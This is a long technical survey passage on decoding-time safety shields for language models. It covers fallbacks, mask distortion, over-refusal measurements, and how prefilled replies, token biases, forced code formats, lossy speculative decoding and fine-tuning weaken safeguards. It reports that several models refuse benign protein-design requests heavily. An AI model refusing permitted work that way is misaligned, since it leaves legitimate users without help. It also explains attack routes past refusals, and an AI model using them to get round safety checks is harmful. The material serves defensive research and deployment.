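Könighofer and colleagues describe a standard way for robot shields to protect a goal such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination". The shield blocks only moves that would make the goal impossible, such as a detour that would drain the battery. It then relies on an assumption about the agent, for example that the agent sometimes acts at random and so eventually tries every move the shield allows. Without such an assumption, the shield has to force particular actions, and it may step in too early, when the agent might have reached the goal unaided a little later.

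A language model meets this assumption only in part. Sampling from the full distribution gives every token a chance, although greedy and truncated decoding do not. The larger problem is that replies end. A drone that wanders can still arrive later, but the end-of-text token closes a reply for good. Suppose a model has begun to refuse, and each further token has a 0.1% chance of turning to the answer and a 5% chance of ending the reply. The chance that it ever answers is

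0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%.

If the reply could never end, the chance would be 100%.

The shield could block the end-of-text token until the reply contains an answer. This works for closing brackets, because software can tell when every bracket is closed. To recognize an answer, the shield would need a judge, and the model might keep writing without satisfying it. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models under such constraints sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and that smaller models do so more often. A length limit stops the repetition but still leaves the user without an answer.

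Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, steer the agent towards its goal instead of waiting for it to get there. Their shield raises the probability of actions that make progress, by an amount the user can adjust. A robot can follow its own plans most of the time and head for the charger urgently when its battery is low. They prove that a weak enough setting loses almost no reward, provided the robot can travel between any two states in the winning region. A model writing text cannot return to an earlier prefix by itself, and nobody has a map showing which tokens lead to a good answer. The model's tendency to answer therefore has to come from training, and the shield must not destroy it.

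Another option is to relax the goal. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that detects when an assumption behind its rules no longer holds. The shield then rewrites the rules so that the goal stays achievable, and weakens the goal only when necessary. In tests on a mine pump and an Atari game, the shielded agents followed the rules and earned close to the best possible reward. The equivalent for text is to answer the safe part of a question.

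### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to stop, or to stop and print a fixed refusal. Both take effect immediately and need no further computation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *SafeSpec* that the safety score of a single passage is noisy, so a hard stop turns every false alarm into a refusal. Stopping also discards reasoning that may have been partly right, and frequent stops can prevent the model from finishing a long task. The harm is greater when another program depends on the reply. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that one refusal ends the whole run in an automated research pipeline.

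Backtracking keeps the good part of the reply. In SafeSpec, a small model drafts each passage and a larger one checks it. If the safety score is too low, the system deletes the passage, inserts a reminder to check for harm and draws several new versions. It keeps the one with the highest score. If each draw is safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent draws is safe is

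1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each draw is safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of 20 draws is safe is 64% for p = 0.05 but only 2% for p = 0.001. Attacks can push p that low. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested three models that reason about images, and even the best of 20 draws stayed below the safety threshold. When the researchers inserted a short safety phrase before sampling, two draws were enough. Resampling under attack therefore works much better if the system also changes the prefix.

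Designers must also decide how far back a shield should go when it rejects text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that it is wasteful to restart a reply of several pages because of one toxic phrase, and trains models to return to a chosen point instead. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to commands that an agent sends to other software, and discards only the tokens after the last valid part of the command. A deployer who streams replies has to hold each passage until the check is complete.

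A safe partial answer is often the most useful fallback, but the model has to be able to write one. When asked for the specifications to ignite a fireworks compound, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers found the model trained to give such answers more helpful in 53% of cases, and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is meant to achieve a similar effect without retraining. It keeps the decision to refuse but steers the model towards explaining the refusal and suggesting alternatives.

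Handing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, gives legitimate users an answer and limits what an attacker can gain. But the deployer has to run a second model, and that model's answers are likely to be worst on the hard questions for which the user chose the stronger one.

These fallbacks differ in whether they preserve the shield's guarantee.

| Fallback | Does the guarantee still hold? |
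|---|---|
| Stop the reply | Yes, if the text so far is acceptable as a finished reply, which half a JSON file is not |
| Print a fixed refusal | Yes, if the refusal and the text before it are acceptable together |
| Backtrack and resample | Yes, if the system refuses when its attempts run out |
| Give a safe partial answer | Only if the shield checks the answer like any other text |
| Take the least bad candidate | No |
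| Hand over to a weaker model | Only if a shield with the same guarantee also checks that model's replies |

### When every candidate fails

When all 40 candidate tokens fall below its threshold c, value-filtered decoding picks the one with the highest value as a fallback. Einbinder and colleagues assume that some token passes at every prefix the filter can reach, and prove from this that the chance of a safe ending is at least c at every point in the reply. Using the fallback even once breaks this guarantee. If c is 0.5 and a jailbreak leaves only candidates with values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the filter picks the one at 0.2, and the reply would end unsafely 80% of the time if the base model wrote the rest.

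Two weaker guarantees still hold. If the values are exact, filtering cannot make a safe reply less likely, because the filter never picks a token with a lower value than its first draw, which is the token the base model would have written. The limit on unnecessary interventions also holds, because it depends only on how often the filter rejects a first draw.

In most tests, the filter used the fallback in fewer than 10% of replies. At the most aggressive setting on HH-RLHF, that rose to about 70%, whether the filter drew 10 candidates or 80. Since extra candidates made no difference, the threshold was probably above the value of nearly every token available at those points. Refusing instead of using the fallback could restore the floor, but at this setting it would cut short about 70% of replies.

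SafeSpec has the same weakness. It limits the number of retries to avoid endless loops, and if they all fail, the passage it keeps may still be below the threshold. A deployer who needs a firm guarantee has to replace this last step with a refusal, which makes the model less useful.

### How masks distort the output

A mask can make every reply follow the rule and still make the replies worse. In the three-word example, a mask that acts only on later tokens leaves the probability of "Sure" at 0.50. Conditioning the model on the reply being safe, which keeps the safe replies in their original proportions, lowers it to 0.30.

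| First word | Share with a mask on later tokens | Share when conditioned on safety | Average increase in a safe reply's probability under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.30 | × 1.0 |
| "Well" | 0.30 | 0.40 | × 1.1 |
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.30 | × 2.5 |

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every safe reply by the same factor, about 1.5. Masking raises the probability of safe replies that follow "Sure", the riskiest opening, more than that of other safe replies. In the general formula given in *AdapTrack* (2025), masking divides a text's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. The texts that gain most are therefore those where the mask removed the most probability.

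*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1, so each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. But a mask allows either digit at the first step. If the model picks 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time.

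The distortion can also produce text that the model would almost never write on its own. In an example from *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), a masked model writes AB half the time even though it gives B a probability of only 1 in 10,000 after A. Once the model picks A, the mask blocks every likelier continuation. A shield that blocks harmful words one by one can similarly push a reply into odd or broken sentences.

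Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that a mask causes no distortion exactly when every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid text. In general, the correct probability is

q(token) = p(token) · Φ(token) / Z,

where Φ is the chance that the base model, continuing freely after that token, completes a valid text. If "valid" means "safe", Φ is the value function. For the three words, the formula gives the conditioned shares in the table.

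Distortion is small when violations are rare. After most prefixes, a model is very unlikely to write sixteen digits in a row, so Φ is close to 1 for nearly every token and the digit rule changes little. Distortion can be large for strict formats. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masked and correct output on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, the gap was 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats and 0.996 on a task with nested brackets.

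### What a correction costs

Rejection sampling removes the distortion completely by drafting whole replies until one complies. In the three-word example, this takes 1.5 drafts on average. In the bracket task, Qwen3-8B produced a valid text only about once in ten million attempts, so rejection sampling would be impractical.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates Φ from earlier samples and adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. The estimates improve with more samples, but this takes time. Özgü and colleagues found the method up to 20 times slower than plain masking. With the samples available in their tests, its output was on average even further from the correct distribution than masked output.

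Their method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. It draws 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar, records which are valid, and trains a small model to predict validity from the next token and the current state of the parser, the software that tracks the grammar. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and reduced the divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five. It has to be refitted for each model and grammar, which takes minutes.

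*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents an exact method that records invalid prefixes and avoids drawing them again. In a small trial by Özgü and colleagues, the method took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output and rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

No fast exact method is likely to exist for every grammar. Nie and colleagues prove that computing Φ exactly is #P-hard in general, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient solution. They could compute it on a small bracket task, where using it closed 97% of the gap. Looking only one token ahead closed 14% and barely slowed generation, but it made the output worse for some JSON formats. Rules about meaning need approximations too. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a much simpler statistical model in place of the language model to estimate how likely a text is to end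 up with a desired quality.

Developers can also make the base model more likely to choose allowed tokens, which reduces the distortion from the mask. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures this distortion at one step as log(1/a), where a is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The distortion is 0.01 when a is 0.99 and 4.6 when a is 0.01. The paper's method lets the model write a free draft and applies the mask only to a second version, because the draft makes the allowed tokens more likely. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model while the grammar constrains its output. On two of its tasks, one pass of greedy decoding then scored higher than methods that drew ten samples.

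Safety training has a similar benefit, because the shield has little to remove when the base model rarely starts a harmful continuation, so it changes the replies less. Safety training also reduces the compute needed by methods that resample. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) found that its sampler runs faster when the base model already follows the rule well.

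### How often models refuse harmless requests

Trained models and the filters around them both cause over-refusal, and users of a hosted model usually cannot tell which one refused. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, each set asking for the same task with different proteins. The benign version used an ordinary human protein, and the dual-use version used one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin. Each model answered each prompt five times.

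| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

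The difference between a model's refusal rates on dual-use and benign prompts is more informative than either rate alone. Kimi refused almost everything and DeepSeek almost nothing, so neither distinguished much between the two kinds of protein. Grok distinguished them best. Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every dual-use prompt. The stricter version was therefore less useful in this field, with no measured gain in safety. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always right.

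A low refusal rate can also mean that a model has little protection. On 15 further prompts with clearly harmful intent, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only 1 of 75 attempts.

Weidener and colleagues stress that they measured the whole service, including any filters around the model. For the 15 harmful prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model came back as filtered content. In the main test, 99.8% of Anthropic refusals cited safety policy, which suggests a few standard responses rather than reasoning about each case. Refusals also depended on the task. For benign proteins, the four Anthropic models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable.

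A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic can hide over-refusal of legitimate users whose questions resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged only 0.05% of real conversations during a month of testing. If protein designers sent one message in 2,000 and a filter blocked all of them, the overall rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points. A deployer therefore has to measure over-refusal separately for each such group of users.

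Other tests show how much the refusal rate depends on the prompts. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 913 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of them, and a version with added safety components refused 1.86%, a difference of about five replies. The test counted a reply as a refusal if its opening resembled a standard refusal, so it would miss replies that were vague without explicitly refusing.

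Across 18 of the 19 models, Weidener and colleagues found that 20% of replies to benign prompts were refusals and a further 18% were incomplete, hedged or evasive.

Harmless changes of wording can also trigger refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to adopt the persona of a member of a social group and then do simple tasks, such as rating how polite or offensive a text is. Gemma-2-9B refused 7.7% of the politeness tasks and 13.2% of the offensiveness tasks. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than their predecessors, but newer Gemma models refused more often.

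### Signs that a shield is too strict

Short replies are the easiest sign to spot that a shield is making a model less useful. The deployer can run the same harmless prompts with the shield on and off and compare the lengths of the replies. If replies are much shorter with the shield on, it is probably ending them early. This comparison can miss evasive answers, which can be as long as good ones.

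Repeated restarts show that little of the model's text passes the shield. When Einbinder and colleagues tightened their filter from the second-strictest setting to the strictest on HH-RLHF, the share of replies that needed the fallback rose from about 10% to about 70%, but the share of safe replies did not rise. If restarts climb without a matching gain in safety, the deployer should loosen the threshold.

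Falling task scores are more direct evidence of lost usefulness, if the tasks are harmless. Between the loosest and strictest settings, the share of replies that a judge model rated helpful fell from 50% to 42% on HH-RLHF and from 57% to 47% on BeaverTails, another public dataset. However, the judge was instructed to count help with a crime as helpful, and refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful, so part of the decline is what the shield was meant to achieve. A separate score for harmless requests would show how much the shield reduces the model's usefulness.

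Deployers can also learn from users' reactions that a shield is too strict. Many users will rephrase a blocked question, and if the new wording gets through and the answer is harmless, the first block was probably unnecessary. Attackers rephrase too, so people have to read a sample of the blocked questions and their rephrased versions before anyone loosens the rule. Other users give up instead of rephrasing, so the deployer should also count the conversations that end right after a block.

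## What still holds when the user controls decoding

Every guarantee for a shield assumes that the shield's owner runs the decoder, but many services let users change part of the decoder, and anyone who runs a downloaded model controls all of it. Safety trained into the weights is less exposed to such changes, because the weights produce the same scores for a given prefix however the decoder uses them. But those scores give no protection if the decoder cannot pick the safe replies.

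### Five levels of access

The weights stay fixed in every row of this table.

| What the user controls | Shields that still act | Trained safety that still acts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words of the prompt | All of the provider's shields | All of it, under the settings the provider tested |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Masks and streaming checks; learned shields, if calibrated for the setting | Most of it, but high temperatures make rare unsafe replies more common |
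| Token biases or a prefilled opening | Masks and streaming checks, if they also cover the text the user supplied | Safety that acts later in the reply; refusals that depend on the opening words may fail |
| The output format | Masks and streaming checks, if the system can still refuse outside the format | Safe replies that fit the format |
| The whole decoder | None that the user chooses to remove | Only the model's preference for safe text, which the decoder can override |

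Changing the sampling settings does limited but sometimes measurable damage to safety. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with an unsafe word otherwise. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds of refusal, so they fall from 999:1 to about 32:1. The unsafe opening then appears in about 3% of replies instead of 0.1%.

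A mask still blocks a token at any temperature, because a score of minus infinity always gives a probability of zero. The provider should apply the mask first, because if a user sets top-k to 1 and the decoder applies that setting before the mask, the mask may remove the only token left. The provider also has to recalibrate any learned shield for every range of settings it offers.

Token biases can overwhelm a shield that only reweights tokens, but no finite bias can restore a token that a mask has removed. Controlled decoding with λ = 10 can favour the safest token over the most dangerous one by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A bias of 100 points, the most that OpenAI's interface has allowed, multiplies a token's odds by e¹⁰⁰.

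When a user prefills the opening of a response, the model no longer chooses its first words, on which much of its trained safety depends. Prefilling also affects shields. An automaton that counts digits has to include those in the prefill. A value filter may start from a prefix whose value is already below its threshold, in which case it is no longer guaranteed to find an acceptable token.

A user with full control of decoding can delete the provider's shield, so no decoding-time guarantee remains. The model still has its trained refusals, but a determined user can override them too.

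### When the safe reply is unavailable

These failures share a mechanism. Safety training teaches a model certain safe replies, usually refusals in ordinary language. When a decoder makes those replies impossible, their probability shifts to the remaining outputs, which the training may have done little to make safe.

Consider two models that receive the same request for malicious code.

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
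|---|---|---|
| Refusal in words | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Harmless code | 0.01% | 0.099% |
| Harmful code | 0.09% | 0.001% |

An ordinary safety test would barely distinguish model A from model B. But if a format allows only code and keeps the code replies in their original proportions, 90% of model A's replies are harmful, compared with 1% of model B's. (A real mask works token by token, so the exact shares would differ.) Safety under a restricted format therefore depends on the relative probabilities the model assigns to replies it almost never gives in normal use.

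Zhang, Lu and Li reported in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026) that ten popular models produced malicious code much more often when the decoder forced them to reply in code.

### Training a safe reply in the permitted format

Their remedy, CodeShield, uses DPO to train the model to prefer a refusal in words over harmless code, and harmless code over harmful code. When the model can output only code, it should then write something harmless that does not carry out the request.

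The training data covers 2,000 malicious requests. For each one, the researchers collected a refusal, a harmful program and five harmless snippets drawn at random from a public collection of code. They paired each snippet with the refusal, as the worse reply, and with the harmful program, as the better one, which gives 20,000 pairs. The snippets vary because a single reply, such as an empty program, would offer no protection if the output format excluded it. The researchers also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their skills.

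For comparison, they trained other copies only to prefer refusals over harmful code. The table shows the percentage of malicious requests that led to harmful output, averaged over two test sets.

| Model | Permitted output | Original model | Refusal training only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Anything | 28.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| | Code only | 83.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anything | 71.9 | 34.3 | 22.6 |
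| | Code only | 84.3 | 45.5 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Anything | 54.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| | Code only | 66.7 | 46.6 | 7.9 |

After refusal training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B appeared safe in the ordinary test, where it could write anything, but was almost unprotected when it could write only code. CodeShield protected all three models in both settings, although Qwen2.5-7B still produced harmful output for more than a fifth of requests in the ordinary test.

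The effect on programming performance was mixed. The average share of programming problems solved on the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for LLaMA3-8B. It rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, probably because of the additional coding tasks.

Zhang, Lu and Li also tested an attacker who knew about the training and adapted the format to it. The rate of harmful output then ranged from 4.4% to 12.6% across the models and test sets, compared with 3.3% to 9.7% under the standard format. The language model that judged these replies agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100 samples, so differences of a few points mean little.

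The evidence comes from three small models writing Python. A deployer who offers other formats would have to test them separately and perhaps train for them. If the model mistakes a legitimate request for a malicious one, CodeShield's safe reply also leaves the user with unrelated code and no explanation. Where the deployer designs the format, it is simpler to include a field for refusals.

### Faster serving can weaken safety without an attack on the decoder

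Providers also change decoding themselves, usually to save time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all at once. Let p be the draft model's probability for a proposed token and q the target model's. The standard rule accepts the token with probability

min{1, q/p}.

After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens where q exceeds p, in proportion to q − p. The result follows the target model's distribution exactly, so engineers call the method lossless.

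Lossy versions of speculative decoding accept more of the draft to save more time. One adds a constant ε to the acceptance ratio q/p. Suppose the target model is cautious, the draft model is not, and ε = 0.3.

| First token | Draft model | Target model | Lossless output | Lossy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| "Well" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

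The system now accepts 74% of proposed tokens instead of 50%, but it opens with "Sure" two and a half times as often. With the values used throughout for these three words (1.0, 0.9 and 0.4), the chance of a safe reply falls from 92% to 82%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured this effect for six lossy methods and proposed a correction, SecureSD. They prove that the average change in any score between 0 and 1 is at most

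Σₜ TVₜ · Iₜ,

where TVₜ is the largest distance between the lossy and the target distribution at token t, and Iₜ is the most that the choice of that token can change the expected score. For the first word in the example, the limit is 0.24 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14, and the actual change is 0.10.

On jailbreak prompts, both factors were largest in the first few tokens. On mathematics and coding problems, the sensitivity Iₜ was spread more evenly, since a mistake anywhere can make the answer wrong. SecureSD therefore applies the standard rule to the first L tokens of a reply and the lossy rule to the rest.

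The table below gives the share of 200 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, calculated from the paper's retention scores, and the speed relative to the target model alone. The figures for the lossy methods and SecureSD are averages over the six methods and a wide range of settings, some of them very aggressive.

| Decoding | Qwen3-8B: attacks that succeed | Speed | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeed | Speed |
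|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 10.5% | 1.00 | 8.5% | 1.00 |
| Lossless | 9% | 1.05 | 16% | 1.33 |
| Lossy | 26% | 1.54 | 34% | 1.74 |
| SecureSD, first token | 7% | 1.57 | 31% | 1.75 |
| SecureSD, first four tokens | 6% | 1.54 | 8% | 1.73 |

One strictly checked token was enough for Qwen, but Llama needed about four. The lossless method should match the target model, so Llama's 16% suggests that these figures can be off by several points for other reasons.

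Standard benchmarks would have shown little sign of the problem. Lossy decoding kept 93% of the Qwen target model's advantage over its draft model in mathematics and 87% in coding, but only 78% of its advantage in resisting jailbreaks. On the useful tasks, it was at most 7% faster than lossless decoding, so for models of this size, a deployer could avoid the problem by using the lossless method and lose very little speed.

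With larger target models, correcting one token raised retained jailbreak resistance from 73% to 97% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 57% to 69% for Llama-3.3-70B, which probably also needs a longer correction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend testing several correction lengths on a small set of prompts, or choosing a fairly long one if no suitable prompts exist. Checking eight tokens reduced the speed-up on jailbreak prompts by only about 0.05.

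They also tried prompts designed to delay the harmful part of the reply until after the strict checks. With 12 tokens checked, the attack success rate on Llama fell from 64% to 45%, close to the target model's own 42%. This kind of correction can make replies about as safe as the target model's, but not much safer.

### What providers have withdrawn and what they still offer

Anthropic has removed controls from successive models. The changes below come from its *Release notes* (2026) and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

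| Model, with its 2026 release | Change |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | No prefilled replies |
| Opus 4.7, April | Error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| Sonnet 5, June | The same error |
| Opus 5.5, September | Developers can no longer force a tool call or switch off reasoning |
| Haiku 5.5, October | Errors for sampling settings and prefilled replies |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | A check for edits to the earlier conversation, on every account |

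Whatever the reasons for these changes, several of them keep safe replies available. A forced tool call requires the model to send a command to other software, so it cannot refuse in words. Opus 5.5 can always answer in text instead. Keeping the reasoning on also preserves the effect of any safety training that relies on the model reasoning about a policy before it answers.

The check on earlier conversation applies only when a developer changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced before the change. It prevents developers from reusing the model's stored reasoning in a conversation that did not produce it. On Opus 5.5, developers can still edit the conversation by having the system drop the affected reasoning and continue.

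OpenAI's limits vary within a model family. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5 nano accepted only the default temperature, while another found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted temperature, top-p and token biases. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not return token probabilities, so a customer could not run a check that relies on them.

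More of OpenAI's reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p if the developer turns reasoning off, according to a post in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. Deployers should test that combination separately, because it lets developers change how outputs are sampled and removes any safety that depends on reasoning.

Forced formats remain widely available because businesses depend on them. OpenAI, the hosting company Fireworks AI, and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang all let users supply a grammar. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a more limited option, in which the developer supplies a JSON schema and constrained decoding makes the reply match it. The model can write a refusal in a free-text field, but it may have no way to refuse if the schema allows only numbers and fixed choices. The developer guide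 *Claude API Structured Output* reports that a safety refusal overrides the schema, so the customer's software has to accept replies that don't match it.

Providers also run their output checks on their own computers, where users cannot edit them. Opus 5.5 has a biology classifier as well as the cybersecurity one. Such classifiers check the text regardless of the decoding settings, though they may be less accurate on formats that were rare in their training data. Since October, companies that resell access have been able to tell Anthropic which customer sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one abusive customer without cutting off the others.

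### A checklist for deployers

A deployer should expose a control only if users need it and the deployer can test its full range.

| Control | Safer way to offer it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | A narrow range, applied after any mask | Repeat each safety prompt many times at both ends of the range |
| Token biases | A short list of permitted tokens and a low maximum | Check that masks hold at the maximum and that the model can still refuse and end its reply |
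| Prefilled replies | Only openings the deployer has written | Run harmful prompts with every opening, and check that shields read the opening too |
| Output formats | A fixed set, each with a way to refuse | Run harmful and harmless prompts in every format, and count both harmful replies and needless refusals |
| Reasoning on or off | Always on for risky subjects | Compare safety results in both modes |
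| Faster serving | Lossless, or strict checks on the opening tokens | Compare attack success with that of the target model alone |

Controls also need testing in combination. Two temperatures, four formats and two reasoning modes make 16 combinations. If 300 runs of a combination produce no failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, and testing all 16 that thoroughly takes 4,800 runs. Each additional control multiplies the number of runs, which is a good reason to offer few controls.

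The deployer should run the tests through every route users take to the model. OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, ignores sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's interface rejects them with an error. A tester who sets a high temperature through the gateway could record a good result for a setting that never took effect. To catch this, the deployer can send a value that should fail and check that it returns an error.

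The deployer should run new tests when the serving software or the permitted formats change, just as they would for a new model version. They should also be able to withdraw a control without replacing the model.

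## What still holds when the weights are public

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the publisher cannot take them back or make anyone install a fix, whereas a provider can withdraw a risky setting from a hosted model. Only the safety built into the weights comes with every copy, and further training can weaken it.

The consequences depend on who has the copy. An honest deployer wants a safe product and will add protection. A careless fine-tuner also means well, but adapts the model to a new task without checking the effect on safety. A determined misuser wants harmful output and tries to defeat every safeguard.

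| Defence | Honest deployer | Careless fine-tuner | Determined misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's safety training | Works as released | May weaken it by accident | Can remove it |
| Shield around the model | Stops many harmful requests | Keeps it, but must recalibrate any part that reads the model's internal activity | Leaves it off |
| Restoring safety after fine-tuning | Has no need of it | Recovers most of what was lost | Does not use it |
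| Training that resists tampering | May get a less capable model | Gets some protection against small amounts of harmful data | Meets little resistance so far |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Gets a model that knows less about the subject | Keeps the protection | Has to supply the knowledge |
| Encrypted or partly hosted weights | Loses some privacy and freedom to adapt the model | Can make only approved changes | Has to extract or replace the protected part |

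*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) further divides potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with a developer's resources. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn that skill at one level soon helps people at the others, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. A publisher therefore has to judge a release by what a skilled attacker could do, even if few people have that skill.

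### Shields around open models

Honest deployers can add any of the shields described so far, and those who run small models have particular reason to. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) point out in *SAFESHIELD* that compressing a model to fit a phone or an office computer can weaken its safety.

Their system, SafeShield, surrounds a small model with four decisions:

1. Pattern rules and a classifier examine the request and admit or reject it.
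2. A language model identifies what the user wants and chooses how to handle it, for example with special instructions if there are signs of self-harm.
3. If the answer needs outside facts, the system searches a document collection and keeps passages that match well enough.
4. After the model has finished its reply, further checks look for harmful content, for claims that change when the model answers again, and for conflicts with the passages. The system then releases the reply or replaces it.

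Zhou and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Of 400 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection, 63 (15.75%) succeeded against the bare model and 1 (0.25%) against the shielded one. Most of this reduction came from the check on requests. The success rate stayed at 0.25% without the check on replies, but rose to 6.75% without the check on requests.

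SafeShield did less well on other prompts. It blocked 88% of 200 harmful prompts, while the model alone refused 69%. It also blocked 21 of 200 harmless prompts, while the model alone refused 3. On a more varied set of 600 cases, which included trick questions and failed document searches, it made the right decision in 83% of cases overall, but in only 70% of those where the danger was in the reply. The 0.25% is therefore best read as a result for one kind of attack.

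In another test, the first check recorded its rejections but let the requests continue. The system then stopped 54% of harmful prompts, down from 81.5%, so the later checks did not make up for the first.

SafeShield examines finished replies, so users see nothing until the last check finishes. The shield lowered the average time per HarmBench request from about 2.5 seconds to 0.3, but only because it rejected most requests before the model wrote anything. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the check on requests, the average rose to 4.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 when both checks were off. Deployers should expect a similar delay on ordinary traffic, where most requests pass.

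Some publishers release a guard model along with the weights. Tse and colleagues note that anyone can disable it, but they still recommend releasing one because it prevents accidents, discourages unskilled misuse and gives deployers something to build on.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests, with little change in their general ability. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a new job may therefore see it do that job well and have no reason to suspect a problem.

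Even a few training steps can have this effect. In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights to each request, answers, and then discards the changes. Developers use the technique to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested it on open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, each answered ten times. They counted an attack as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful.

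When the models trained only on the text of the request, with no harmful examples, the average success rate rose from 4% to 17%. If every request carried the same risk, this would correspond to an increase from about 0.4% to 1.8% per answer, because

1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

The rate rose from 2% to 24% for Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B, but never exceeded 8% for Llama 3 70B or 2% for Qwen3 32B. More training did not always raise the rate further. Qwen3 8B reached 16% after one step but only 2% after ten. Each of the 50 requests counts for 2 percentage points, so small differences are uninformative. The larger models lost their resistance when the training examples were themselves harmful.

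Antonelli and colleagues designed a warning test for providers, but fine-tuners could use it too. It measures the probability the model assigns to a private set of harmful replies before and after training. If that probability rises a lot, the training has likely weakened the model's safety. The researchers expect attackers to find ways around the test, but this doesn't matter to a fine-tuner who only wants to catch accidental damage. Repeating the full safety tests is still necessary, because a private set covers only some kinds of harm.

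### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

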